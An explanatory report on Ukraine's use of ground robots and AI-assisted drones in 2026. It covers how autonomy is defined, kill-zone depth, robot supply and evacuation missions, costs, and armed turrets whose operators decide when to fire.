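# Ukraine's armed ground robots and AI-guided drones in combat, 2026

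## What makes a weapon autonomous, and why is Ukraine automating?

Ukraine has fought a full-scale Russian invasion since February 2022, and by 2026 uncrewed machines do much of the fighting on both sides. The typical attack weapon is the FPV (first-person-view) drone, a small aircraft, often carrying explosives, that a pilot steers using its camera feed. Ukraine also uses ground robots, small uncrewed vehicles that carry supplies, bring back the wounded and sometimes mount a machine gun. A person controls nearly all of these machines remotely. Between 2024 and 2026, however, software in some of them took over tasks from the operator, including spotting a target in the video, flying the last stretch of an attack and coordinating a few drones at once. Observers disagree about how far this has gone, partly because they disagree about what words mean.

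### Why Ukraine is automating

The front runs for more than 700 miles (about 1,100 km) and has barely moved in four years, according to NPR's *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone* (2026). The kill zone is the strip on both sides of the front where drones can see and hit almost anything that moves. Its depth depends on how far drones can fly. A Ukrainian drone soldier said in *Inside Ukraine's kill zone*, by the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT, that both sides used to have only simple FPV drones with a range of 5 to 7 km. Euromaidan Press' *Storm a treeline?* puts the zone's depth at 3 to 5 km in 2023–24.

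Estimates for 2026 are several times larger, but they vary. In March the BBC's *Armed robots take to the battlefield in Ukraine war*, republished by Graphic Online, put the zone at 20 to 25 km from the line of contact. The trade site DroneXL (2026), covering the same BBC report, put it at roughly 15 km. Brigadier General Yevhen Lasiichuk, whose corps fights near Pokrovsk in the east, also says 20 to 25 km on each side and expects 30 km by the end of the year, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's eastern kill zone is 25 km deep*. NPR gives 10 to 20 miles (16 to 32 km) on either side. These are commanders' and reporters' estimates for different sectors and months, and some don't make clear whether they cover one side of the line or both. About 20 km on each side is a reasonable working figure.

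Movement inside the zone is very slow. Taras Myshak, a Ukrainian brigade spokesman, told NPR of a group that needs four hours to walk one kilometre because it hides each time it hears a drone. Moving at night is worse because thermal cameras detect body heat. The analyst Rob Lee says in the same report that Ukraine has fewer than ten soldiers per mile in many places, mostly underground. Reuters' *Inside Ukraine's Kill Zone* similarly describes teams of two or three in dugouts who act as lookouts and call in drone strikes.

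Ukraine also has a severe shortage of soldiers and growing difficulty recruiting more, the BBC reports. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that officers and manufacturers agreed that the central aim was to remove soldiers from direct combat, though they had no written strategy for it.

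RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) notes that a remotely operated robot spares its operator's life if the enemy destroys it, but does not drastically reduce the number of people an army needs. In *Russia and Ukraine wage high-tech war in the 'death zone'*, Indyukhova (2026) describes a night delivery near Kupiansk, where she watched a pilot steer a single supply robot from 40 km away while a second command post flew a reconnaissance drone to escort it. To need fewer people, an army has to let one operator run several machines or make the machines easier to use. Software could make both possible. CSIS reports that soldiers can now learn to operate drones with autonomous features in anywhere from 30 minutes to a day.

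The other pressure is jamming, which uses radio noise to break the link between a machine and its operator or to block satellite navigation. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri, traces the contest year by year. In 2022 Russia answered Ukraine's reconnaissance drones with jammers on trucks. During 2023 jammers shrank to devices of 1 to 30 kg, small enough for one soldier or vehicle to carry. Drones that trail a fibre-optic cable appeared in 2024. They have no radio link to jam, but they are heavier, slower and harder to fly. Experts at Dignitas, a Ukrainian charity, told the researchers that Russian interference had cut the accuracy of Excalibur, a satellite-guided artillery shell, from 70% to 6% at the height of the 2023 offensive.

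Software is another way around jamming, because a drone that can finish its attack alone no longer needs the radio link at the end. It also helps where nobody is jamming, since hills and the curve of the Earth block the signal at long range. CSIS estimates that around 10 to 20% of hand-flown strikes succeed, compared with around 70 to 80% of strikes with autonomous navigation. Crews then need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. This improvement explains the enthusiasm for autonomy, but the figures deserve some caution because they come from dozens of interviews with military officials and with companies, some of which sell such systems, rather than from a controlled trial.

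### One attack, step by step

Soldiers call the steps of an attack the kill chain: find, identify, track, decide, strike, and assess. In an ordinary FPV drone attack, people do all six. The Khartiia Brigade of Ukraine's National Guard, which fights near Kharkiv, let reporters watch much of the process.

The first step is to find possible targets. At the brigade's command post, Indyukhova saw soldiers scan video from reconnaissance drones and fixed cameras for litter in an abandoned village, freshly turned earth or a small pile of wood in a yard. Identifying what they have found is harder. A pilot called Oleksiy noticed marks beside a well that looked like animal tracks but might have been left by someone stopping for water, so he noted the place for a later check. Soldiers then track a suspicious place or vehicle, watching it long enough to learn what is going on. Once the brigade is satisfied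 that it has found a Russian hideout, it decides to send combat drones. A pilot flies the FPV drone by hand until it strikes, and another crew films from above to assess the result.

An attack by the same brigade in 2025 shows where this chain tends to break. According to The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025), a surveillance drone spotted signs that a Russian drone team had moved into warehouses near Borysivka. A pilot tried twice to hit the warehouses with standard quadcopters, but Russian jammers stopped both. A pilot called Lipa and his navigator, Bober, then tried with a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Bober compared the camera image with a digital map and agreed that they had the right building. Lipa locked the drone onto it and flipped a switch. The Bumblebee lost its signal on the way down but kept going and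 exploded against an outside wall. Another drone streamed the result, though it was unclear whether the blast had hurt anyone.

So the software did one step of the six, and people did the other five. It can do more than that elsewhere:

| Step | What software can take over | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Rank live drone feeds by how much is happening in them | CSIS |
| Identify | Recognise military equipment, on average from about 1 km away in combat | CSIS |
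| Track | Follow a moving object that the pilot has marked | The New York Times |
| Decide | Officially nothing; people keep the decision to attack | CSIS, Kostiuk and colleagues |
| Strike | Fly the last stretch without the pilot (terminal guidance) | The New York Times |
| Assess | Help staff log events such as destroyed vehicles, though people still do most of this | CSIS |

The New York Times reported that at the end of 2025, no publicly known drone in the war automated every step. But some designers had begun to combine consecutive steps. The company X-Drone had trained software to search for a stationary target, such as an oil-storage tank, identify it and hit it with no pilot at the controls.

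### Degrees of autonomy

With a remote-controlled weapon, the operator steers, aims and fires. A semi-autonomous weapon completes an attack by itself on a target that a person has chosen, as the Bumblebee did. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. "Human in the loop" means that a person must approve each attack before it happens. Some writers use the phrase more loosely, and CSIS applies it to operators who can override the machine. That is a weaker check than required approval, because the attack goes ahead, rather than being blocked, if the operator is distracted or the link is down.

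The two definitions that matter most in the debate come from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the laws of war, and the US Defense Department, and their core is nearly the same. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the American definition of a weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) likewise requires that the weapon both select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, notes that the American categories rest on the operator's role rather than on technical sophistication, and the ICRC says that an autonomous weapon need not use AI at all.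 Both definitions include weapons that a human supervises and can switch off.

They differ beyond that core. The ICRC adds that the weapon fires when a sensor reading matches a general "target profile", such as the shape or heat signature of a type of vehicle, so the user cannot know in advance exactly who or what it will hit, or when. By this definition, a landmine is a crude autonomous weapon, and some loitering munitions, which circle until a target appears, are also autonomous. A drone that only locks onto a target someone has already picked is not, and the ICRC excludes it from its analysis, along with software that only advises human decision-makers. The American directive is broader because it also sets rules for semi-autonomous weapons (Human Rights Watch, 2023).

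The ICRC and the U.S. Department of Defense also define autonomous weapons for different purposes. The ICRC seeks a treaty that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restrict the rest. The department's policy allows autonomous weapons if commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It has never banned them or required a human in the loop. Before the policy was revised in 2023, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* challenged the common belief that it did.

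The American text quoted here dates from January 2023, and in June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered another update within 90 days. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recommends that the new definition cover the software that combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike, even if the drone that carries out the strike is simple. This would include the kind of software that the ICRC excludes when the software only supports a human decision.

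The Bumblebee at Borysivka was not autonomous under either definition, because Lipa chose the building. X-Drone's software is harder to classify, since the same hardware and code could be semi-autonomous or autonomous depending on the instruction. If a person has picked out one particular oil tank, the drone is semi-autonomous. If the instruction amounts to "find an oil tank in this area", the drone is choosing among whatever matches the profile, and it would be autonomous under both definitions.

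### What "autonomous" means in Ukraine

CSIS found in March 2025 that Ukraine had no formal definition of "autonomy" or "autonomous weapons system" in law or policy. Its military used "autonomous" interchangeably with "unmanned", or for any machine with some basic automatic function such as navigation. Kostiuk and colleagues repeated the finding in February 2026, but they cite CSIS for it, so their paper isn't independent confirmation. The United States has a definition, but people still routinely conflate semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous weapons, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

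This makes news from the front easy to misread. When Mykhailo Fedorov, then first deputy prime minister, told The New York Times that Ukraine needed to buy "more autonomous drones", he could have meant anything from a drone that holds its course under jamming to one that selects its own targets. The BBC writes of "killer robots" and "robot wars", but an officer in the same report says that a human operator decides whether to open fire. The BBC also refers to "swarms" of drones over Ukraine, though strictly the word means drones that coordinate with each other through software.

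Headlines exaggerate autonomy even more. An autumn 2026 article by Kuzakov and Martyshchenko for Radio Svoboda has a headline that translates as "Found it, hit it. Already without an operator". The summary beneath it quotes someone praising software that sees a target from a kilometre away, before "you" do, and guides onto it with a little square, so in that account a person is still watching the screen. Even careful analysts use the word in two senses. CSIS states that autonomy is "not yet present on the battlefield" and, a few paragraphs later, credits "autonomous navigation" with most of the improvement in strikes. Both can be true, because the first statement is about whole missions and the second is about one function. When reading any report of an autonomous weapon in this war, it helps to check what the person chose and how specific that choice was.

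### Timeline, late 2024 to late 2026

- December 2024: Ukraine attacks Russian positions near Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry; people operate all of them remotely, CSIS reports.
- Spring 2025: Bumblebee drones pass 1,000 combat flights, by the manufacturer's count in The New York Times.
- August 2025: Ukraine formally adopts Delta, its army's software for sharing battlefield information and assigning targets, according to an army news report that Kostiuk and colleagues cite.
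- December 2025: NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian company, ends the year having supplied more than 50,000 terminal-guidance modules to frontline units, The New York Times reports.
- March 2026: The BBC reports on a ground-robot battalion in Ukraine's K2 brigade, the world's first by its commander's account.
- April 2026: RAND discusses the capture of a Russian position by remotely operated robots.
- 5 June 2026: A US presidential memorandum orders the Pentagon to update its autonomous-weapons directive, CSIS reports.
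- 25 August 2026: Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that Ukrainian investigators found object-recognition software in the wreckage.
- 26 September 2026: Fedorov, by now a former defence minister, launches an "Army of Robots" and aims to take a Russian position without infantry within a year, according to YAC News' *Fedorov, architect of Ukraine's Army of Drones, launches an Army of Robots* (2026).

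## What work do Ukraine's ground robots do?

Ukraine's ground robots mostly carry things. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, one of the army's heaviest users of ground robots, about 95 percent of robot tasks are supply runs or evacuations and 2 percent are combat, according to Bidochko (2026), *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*. The remaining tasks, roughly 3 percent, are engineering work such as laying and clearing mines. Koval (2026), *UGVs Are Basically Glovo at War*, reports almost the same split, but both accounts rely on interviews with Viktor Pavlov, an officer in the brigade's robot battalion who uses the call sign Stark. The Khartiia Brigade separately describes logistics as its robots' most important role.

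Figures for the whole army show a similar pattern but are less exact. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* reports that most missions are for supply or evacuation, and that robots with gun turrets had carried out only dozens of assaults by September 2026. Larger attacks have followed. Axe's (2026) *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* describes one of them, though 28 robots is a tiny number compared with tens of thousands of deliveries a month.

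Rescues also make up a small share of missions. Units of the Third Army Corps, which includes the 3rd Assault Brigade, ran more than 18,000 robot missions in a year, moved about 4,500 tons of cargo and brought out more than 600 wounded, according to military officials cited by UNITED24 Media. If each rescue carried one person, about one mission in 30 brought out a wounded soldier. Robots also bring back the dead. Lyuba Shipovich of the charity Dignitas told Small Wars Journal (2025) that this had become one of their main jobs.

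### The last few kilometres

Large trucks can take supplies only as far as distribution points in the rear. From there, soldiers move the load to pickups, then to all-terrain vehicles or motorcycles, and finally onto their own backs. Bidochko writes that each transfer shrinks the load and creates a pattern of movement that Russian reconnaissance can spot. Ground robots take over the last stretch, where a vehicle with a driver would probably not survive.

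A robot typically carries 200 to 300 kg, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence in *Machines instead of people* (2026). The Third Army Corps figures are consistent with this, as 4,500 tons over 18,000 missions averages 250 kg each. Vasyl Korenovskyi, a director at the robot manufacturer RoverTech, says in UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine Builds Its Ground Robots for the Kill Zone* that carrying 500 kg may take up to ten soldiers, while one robot can carry the whole load and make several trips in a night. Trips can be much slower, however. A soldier in an account cited by the Lowy Institute said his unit's single Termit robot made 18 trips in a month and spent 88.5 hours on the move, or nearly five hours per trip. Terrain also limits robots, since infantry can climb, jump and wade across obstacles that stop wheels and tracks, as RAND points out.

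Engineering work exposes soldiers even more than carrying does. ArmyInform's *The architecture of the future battlefield* (2025) describes how the 8th Special Operations Regiment found mines in a gap between two Ukrainian flanks and sent a robot with a mine-clearing trawl ahead of its assault group. The group then entered a settlement and cleared it without losses. Other robots lay mines, put out coils of wire under fire and recover damaged equipment. ArmyInform is the army's own news outlet and focuses on successes, so its examples show what robots can do but not how often they succeed.

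People still do nearly all the driving, but there are early exceptions. A company of the 2nd Shostka Regiment scanned a route with a laser, built a 3D map and let software drive a robot almost 20 km along the route (Mukhina 2026, *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*). That left the crew free to watch for mines and Russian drones. The software only steered the robot and did not select targets, so this robot is far from being an autonomous weapon.

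### What the mission counts measure

The number of recorded missions has risen every month since late 2025. *Ukraine's Robot Army Is Now Running 7,000 Missions a Month* (Kabachynskyi, 2026) gives the figures for November and December, which come from Brave1, the government's defence-technology cluster. The rest come from *Robots at work* (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, 2026). Officials have given the number of units involved for only some months.

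| Month | Missions | Units | Missions per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 2,931 | 67 | 44 |
| December 2025 | 5,251 | – | – |
| January 2026 | 7,511 | 117 | 64 |
| February 2026 | 7,960 | – | – |
| March 2026 | 9,072 | 167 | 54 |
| April 2026 | 11,028 | – | – |
| May 2026 | 14,059 | 230 | 61 |
| June 2026 | 16,664 | – | – |
| July 2026 | 19,940 | – | – |
| August 2026 | 25,143 | – | – |

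Monthly figures for January to March 2026 total 24,543 missions. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has spoken of more than 22,000 missions in three months, which is consistent with that total but may refer to a slightly different period. The count for the year had passed 100,000 by 20 August, according to the Ministry of Defence's *UGVs have performed over 100,000 frontline missions* (2026). By the end of October it had passed 171,000, according to ministry figures cited in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Compete in Challenges Designed to Save Soldiers' Lives*. This implies about 30,000 missions a month in September and October.

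All these figures come from the units, which record their missions in Delta, the army's battlefield software. The ministry counts "logistics and evacuation missions", so its total appears to leave out combat. It doesn't explain in its announcements whether a robot that hits a mine on the way out has completed a mission, or whether a run with two stops counts once or twice, so a mission is best read as one logged trip.

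Units also have a reason to log their trips. Censor.NET's *UGVs have carried out more than 50,000 evacuation and delivery missions* (2026) reports that they earn e-points for robot missions and can exchange them for drones, robots, jammers and components. This reward seems to be fairly new, at least for rescues, because in November 2025 Ukrainska Pravda's *Two wounded Ukrainian soldiers rescued from right under Russians' noses* (2025) reported a complaint at a high-level military meeting that soldiers received no points for evacuating the wounded. In Ukrinform's *Ground-based robotic systems carry out more than 50,000 logistics, evacuation missions*, Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, described the points system's results as verified, but nobody outside the Ukrainian state has publicly audited the count.

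Between January and May the monthly mission total rose by 87 percent while the number of units nearly doubled, from 117 to 230, so the average unit ran about as many missions in May as in January. The growth came mainly from robots spreading to more units, though some of that spread may reflect changes in reporting. Censor.NET describes these as units *using* robots, but Ukrinform describes them as units *reporting* completed missions, and some may have used robots for months before they began to report. Even so, it would be hard to explain a rise from 7,511 missions to 25,143 by changes in reporting alone, especially as the army was buying robots in large numbers.

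### Do robots carry 70 or 90 percent of supplies?

Ground robots handle most frontline deliveries in some units. They carry out 70 percent of the 3rd Assault Brigade's frontline logistics, according to Colonel Anatolii Kulykivskyi, whom the Lowy Institute cites. In the 21st Unmanned Systems Regiment, they handle up to 90 percent of deliveries, according to Bidochko. That regiment is unusual because much of its freight goes to drone crews. In summer 2025, Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, called ground robots the main way to bring munitions, drones and other equipment to drone crews, according to The Insider.

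The 3rd Assault Brigade raised its monthly deliveries by robot from 30 tons in January 2025 to 300 tons a year later, Bidochko reports. The Lowy Institute gives a figure of more than 200 tons in one month and Kyiv Post up to 370 tons, probably because they describe different months. The commander of one of the brigade's robot units, who goes by Makar, said robots had carried as much as 80 percent of supplies in summer, but that their share dropped to about 50 percent as the weather worsened and robots ran short, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's war logistics go robotic in battle zones*.

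These percentages don't necessarily hold for the whole army. In July 2025 Pavlov said that his brigade alone had 50 to 60 percent of all the ground robots in Ukraine's forces, according to Media Center Ukraine's *3rd Assault Brigade accounts for 50-60% of all robotic systems* (2025). Robots have spread widely since then, but in mid-2026 the battalion commander Andrei Kushniarou said that most brigades still had no working specialised robot unit. Soldiers also told Euromaidan Press, in *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook*, that many units were receiving robots with little idea how to plan missions or which models to buy.

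If all of August's 25,143 missions had been supply runs carrying 200 to 300 kg each, robots would have moved roughly 5,000 to 7,500 tons that month. This would match the 3rd Assault Brigade's 300 tons a month in 17 to 25 brigades, and Ukraine has several times that many. The estimate is generous because some missions were evacuations. It suggests that robots carry a substantial but minority share of what the army needs at the front, although needs differ between brigades and the army's total demand isn't public.

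Ground robots share supply work with heavy aerial drones, which deliver almost all the food, water and ammunition to some of the most forward positions, Bidochko writes. Even with both, some soldiers receive too little. In late April 2026 a scandal broke over the 14th Mechanised Brigade, whose troops near Kupiansk had repeatedly gone without food and water. The General Staff attributed the shortages to Russian strikes on the river crossings and to commanders who hid the problem, according to LB.ua's *If there's a chance to replenish supplies at positions* (2026). Fedorov's stated goal is for robots to eventually handle all frontline logistics, which they do not yet do.

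### Two rescues

In March 2026, Ukrainian commanders near Pokrovsk sent a Bizon ground robot to evacuate a casualty along a route they judged too heavily mined and exposed for an ordinary vehicle. The robot travelled about 12 km each way over 12 hours, an average of about 2 km/h. An FPV drone hit the robot and its operators briefly lost contact with it, but it kept going and the soldier survived. Bidochko takes this account from a NATO white paper on unmanned ground vehicles "at the tactical edge".

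Many more robots were lost in an earlier rescue. In autumn 2025 a wounded soldier lay for 33 days with a tourniquet on in a Russian-controlled settlement. The First Separate Medical Battalion reported six failed attempts and six lost robots, four of them from neighbouring units, in a statement carried in Ukrinform's *AFU use robotic complex to evacuate wounded soldier from enemy-controlled territory*. According to ArmyInform, mines blew up some of the robots, FPV drones burned others, and Russian soldiers shot others at close range. Meanwhile, aerial drones brought the soldier food and water.

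The seventh robot was a Maul, a four-wheeled machine with an armoured capsule for one casualty. A mine damaged a wheel, but the operators could still steer, and the Maul completed the 64 km route in just under six hours, 37 km of it on the damaged wheel. *Robot rescue*, an article in the British Army's magazine *Soldier*, places the man around 30 km behind Russian lines. That figure is probably half the length of the route, which would overstate the distance because the robot would have started well back on the Ukrainian side.

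Bidochko acknowledges that losing six machines to rescue one man looks disastrous by the usual measures of attrition, but she argues that the exchange was justified when the alternative was to send rescue teams repeatedly across the same ground. The exchange also made financial sense. Ukrainska Pravda set out to raise 800,000 hryvnias (about $19,000) for a new, upgraded Maul. At that price, six lost robots cost 4.8 million hryvnias, about a third of the roughly 15 million hryvnias ($357,000) that the state pays to the family of a soldier killed in the war. Ihor Ivashchenko, the medical battalion's chief of staff, called the 15-million comparison cynical and justified the expense differently, saying that soldiers fight better when they know someone will come for them.

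The comparison in lives is stronger but more hypothetical. Korenovskyi says that one casualty may need a medic and two stretcher-bearers. Seven attempts on foot would therefore have put 21 people at risk, and Ukrainska Pravda reports that such attempts often end with the whole team killed or wounded. No commander would have sent seven teams, so the soldier would probably have stayed where he was. The robots let the battalion keep trying after the first failures.

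Robots also make supply runs. If one hits a mine, the army loses a machine and its cargo rather than soldiers, whom it struggles to replace. Frontline units often have only 50 to 60 percent of the people they should have, and some have as few as 30 percent, according to Livingstone (2026), in *'We don't have infantry'*.

Ground robots reduce soldiers' exposure to danger much more than they reduce labour. A Ukrainska Pravda reporter watched from the control room as the medical battalion planned and ran another Maul rescue, of two wounded soldiers in the Donbas. Staff spent a day plotting a 20 km route around mines, wire and Russian drones waiting beside roads. During the run, one person drove while navigators called out each turn, because the camera image was poor and the robot responded a quarter of a second late. A radio operator, dispatchers, a jamming crew and the pilot of a small escort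 drone also took part. The first driver was exhausted after three hours, and a second took over. An FPV drone exploded just above the robot as soldiers closed the capsule on the second casualty. Both wounded men survived, but the first man rescued had to have a limb amputated.

This is the best-documented of the rescues, because an outside journalist saw it happen. Most of the others are known only from the units that performed them, which have little reason to publicise the soldiers no robot reached in time. Some rescues took many attempts. In January 2026 the same medical battalion and the 53rd Mechanized Brigade brought out a man with a gunshot wound on the 11th attempt, according to ArmyInform's *Rescuing a soldier on the 11th attempt* (2026). Small Wars Journal warns that a robot can also make things worse for the casualty if it breaks down or loses its signal halfway, leaving them in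 the open under Russian drones.

In 2024 the Ukrainian General Staff modelled the systematic use of ground robots and concluded that it could cut personnel losses by up to 30 percent in the units they support, Bidochko reports in War on the Rocks. The General Staff made this forecast before robots were common, and it doesn't measure how many casualties they have prevented since.

Robots also help make up for a shortage of armoured medical vehicles. Ukraine has only a fifth of the number it needs, according to *Robots won't replace armored vehicles, says Ukrainian company that builds both* (Mukhina, 2026). The company in the title has an interest in selling both, but the medical battalion's experience supports its claim that they complement each other. In the Donbas rescue, the Maul carried each man out of the most dangerous stretch, and an armoured vehicle with medics took him the rest of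 the way.

### Orders, prices and losses

On 18 April 2026 Fedorov said that the ministry planned to contract 25,000 ground robots in the first half of the year, twice as many as in all of 2025. By then it had signed 19 contracts worth 11 billion hryvnias (about $250 million), UNITED24 Media reports. By late July the ministry had contracted "over 22,000", a figure it repeated in August, so it came close to its target but apparently missed the deadline. These figures are for orders, and the ministry's announcements don't give the number of robots that had reached the front.

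Even the 2025 baseline is uncertain. The ministry's comparisons imply that it contracted between 11,000 and 12,500 robots that year, but Pavlov told Koval that the state had bought 15,000 and that combat units had received them all. His own unit obtained most of its robots through charities and sponsors, so state orders don't account for the whole fleet. Units had also used e-points to order robots worth almost 1.9 billion hryvnias in 2026.

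Manufacturers seem able to fill orders on this scale. Borys Drozhak, a co-founder of RoverTech, says his company can assemble up to 30 robots a day, which would be nearly 11,000 a year at that pace. Quality is less certain. Ukrainska Pravda reports that when the 3rd Assault Brigade tested 13 models on a course that resembled combat conditions, only five finished. The medical battalion built the Maul itself because it was disappointed with what companies were selling at the time.

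There is little public information on prices. One fundraiser sought $19,000 for an upgraded Maul, but the Maul is a specialised medical robot, and the state may pay less when it buys simpler models in bulk. If the 19 contracts had covered all 25,000 planned robots, the average price would be only $10,000 per robot, but they probably covered fewer, so the average was probably higher.

Loss rates are the largest gap in the public evidence. The Lowy Institute reports one Ukrainian officer as saying that in some conditions robots fail to reach their destination four times out of five. That figure describes bad conditions rather than the average, and a robot that turns back or gets stuck isn't always lost. Ukraine logged about 33,000 missions from November 2025 to March 2026. The state had bought at least 11,000 robots in 2025, so this is an average of at most three logged missions per robot.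 Many of the robots may have been destroyed early, but others may have arrived late, stood idle or made trips that nobody recorded.

The loss rate largely determines what robot transport costs. A $20,000 robot that carries 250 kg on each trip and survives ten trips delivers supplies for about $8 a kilogram, before fuel, repairs and the crew's time. If a mine or an FPV drone destroys it after one delivery, the cost is $80 a kilogram.

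## How does an armed ground robot fight?

An armed ground robot is a remote-controlled vehicle that carries a machine gun, a grenade launcher or a load of explosives. The Ukrainian company DevDroid makes two of the best-known gun-carrying models, the Droid TW 12.7 and the Droid TW-7.62. The numbers in their names are the calibres of their machine guns in millimetres.

### The robot and its crew

The Droid is a small tracked vehicle that fits in the back of a pickup and takes five minutes to set up, according to *Droid TW* from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. *Droid TW-12.7*, a product page from the arms exporter Spetstechnoexport, lists a top speed of only 7 km/h and a range of up to 25 km. The heavier model costs $26,000 to $29,000, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat robot equipped with Browning 12.7 mm heavy machine gun*.

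The operator turns and fires the gun turret remotely, and a ballistic computer helps with the aim. The gun can hit people or vehicles up to about 1 km away. The ministry says the robots carry 480 to 1,000 rounds, depending on the version, while Euromaidan Press gives 300 for the TW 12.7. A heavy machine gun can fire 300 rounds in less than a minute, so the operator has to fire sparingly. Ukrainian officials complained in Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026) that there is never enough ammunition or battery charge.

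The robot has a daytime camera, a wide-angle camera that shows what is in front of it, and a thermal camera. DevDroid's chief executive, Yurii Poritskyi, says they can detect a person at up to 1,000 metres by day and 600 to 700 metres by body heat, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian DevDroid Deploys AI-Driven Target Detection for UGV Platforms*. The ministry gives longer distances, 1.5 km by day and 1 km at night, but those may be for vehicles, which are easier to spot.

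The operator sits in a shelter with a tablet or gamepad. Because the robot's cameras are close to the ground, a ditch or hedge can block their view, so crews also rely on video from a drone overhead. Reuters journalists visited NC13, the 3rd Assault Brigade's company of attack robots, and watched its operators at work. Their report, published in The Jerusalem Post as *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, describes operators in a command centre in the Kharkiv region watching a black-and-white feed and firing a robot's machine gun along a line of trees. They coordinated over Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers. The deputy commander said the unit runs operations almost every day.

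Experience with aerial drones doesn't prepare someone to operate a ground robot, because a ground robot meets far more obstacles. Recruits from civilian life often need up to six weeks of training, according to Defence Leaders' *Ukrainian Combat Robot Holds Frontline Position for Six Weeks*. NC13's commander, Mykola "Makar" Zinkevych, says in the same article that his unit won't send a person to recover a broken robot and uses other robots when it can.

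### What the AI does and doesn't do

The AI in a Droid is mostly used for target recognition, or finding and labeling possible targets in video. Poritskyi says one mode alerts the operator when anything in the picture moves and another looks specifically for people. The system can also look for military vehicles. DevDroid trained the software on a large amount of real combat footage.

The software can also help to aim. Spetstechnoexport says the gun can be pointed by hand or with "AI-assisted automatic targeting". In an interview for *Inside The Effort To Build Ukraine’s Ground Robot Arsenal* (Altman, 2026), Andrii Hrytseniuk, who heads the government's defence-technology cluster Brave1, says that all of Ukraine's combat turrets use some AI and wouldn't be effective enough without it. He describes this AI as software that recognises, classifies and tracks objects, then recommends an action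 to the operator.

Soldiers who use these robots say the operator decides whether to fire. A deputy commander of a tank battalion, who goes by Afghan, told the BBC in a report republished by Graphic Online that the robots can move, observe and detect the enemy by themselves, but might misidentify someone or attack a civilian. Software that detects people can't necessarily distinguish soldiers from civilians, and nothing in the manufacturer's description suggests that it can recognise someone who is wounded or trying to surrender. Afghan also said that many of the limits on autonomy are self-imposed, for ethical and legal reasons. Ukraine could therefore loosen some of them without better technology.

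There may already be an exception for shooting at drones. Ukraine uses armed robots as small air-defence guns, and Altman asked Hrytseniuk whether these systems find a target, work out its distance, altitude and speed, and "open fire on their own". He answered "Yes" and declined to give details. A turret that did all this would be an autonomous weapon under both the Red Cross and the American definitions, even if it fired only at machines. But his answer is weak evidence, because the question had several parts and he had just described the same software as advising an operator, and it does not cover firing at people.

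### How the operator stays in contact

Radio is the standard link between the TW 12.7 and its operator. Spetstechnoexport gives a working radius of up to 5 km from the control station, much less than the robot could drive on one charge. According to RAND, enemy jamming, bad weather or a hill between the robot and its operator can interrupt the signal.

Satellite internet overcomes the limited range of radio and is harder to jam. According to *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026), Starlink terminals keep operators in contact with their robots for far longer than conventional radio does, partly because the system switches rapidly between frequencies. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, says in the same article that Starlink is "not impervious" to jamming. Russia's Starlink jammers are expensive and as big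 as trucks, and Ukrainian drones keep destroying them, but Russia is working with China on cheaper methods.

The link also depends on a private company. In February 2026, Starlink blocked the Russian military from using its terminals, which gave Ukraine an advantage but also showed how quickly an army can lose the service. The Droid can use mobile phone networks instead where there is coverage.

Nobody can jam a fibre-optic cable. However, the cable limits the robot's range, and a blast, shrapnel or rough ground can cut it, RAND notes. Many aerial attack drones use fibre anyway, but Hrytseniuk says that only a very small percentage of ground robots do. Unlike attack drones, most ground robots have to come back, and a trailing cable makes that difficult.

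A self-driving robot could travel without a link, but building one is very hard. RAND compares the problem to the one facing Waymo's self-driving taxis in London, which is huge and complex even with traffic laws and fairly consistent road markings. A battlefield is at least as complex, and a robot needs a lot of computing power to find its way across one. Putting the computer on board makes the robot much more expensive and complicated, while putting it elsewhere requires a link, which Russia can also jam.

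The 2nd Shostka Regiment avoided part of this problem on its supply route because soldiers had mapped the ground with lasers beforehand. DevDroid says the TW 12.7 can set its own course, but how well it can do so in combat is unclear, according to Business Insider's *A Ukrainian unit told us how its lone gun-toting robot fought off*. Noone reports that the necessary sensors are getting cheaper, but even the latest machine-vision systems struggle with the churned-up ground between the two armies.

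### The robot that held a position for 45 days

The most famous armed robot of the war is a TW 12.7 that NC13, a unit of the Third Army Corps, used in 2025. The corps says the robot defended a key intersection against constant attack for 45 days without any Ukrainian deaths.

A corps spokesperson told Washington Technology that drones watched the area continuously and sent back what they saw in real time. The spokesperson said that once the Ukrainians had confirmed a threat, the operator, some 10 km away, received a signal and opened fire with the robot's machine gun. That distance exceeds the 5 km radius in the exporter's specifications, so the crew probably used a satellite or mobile link, or relayed the radio signal.

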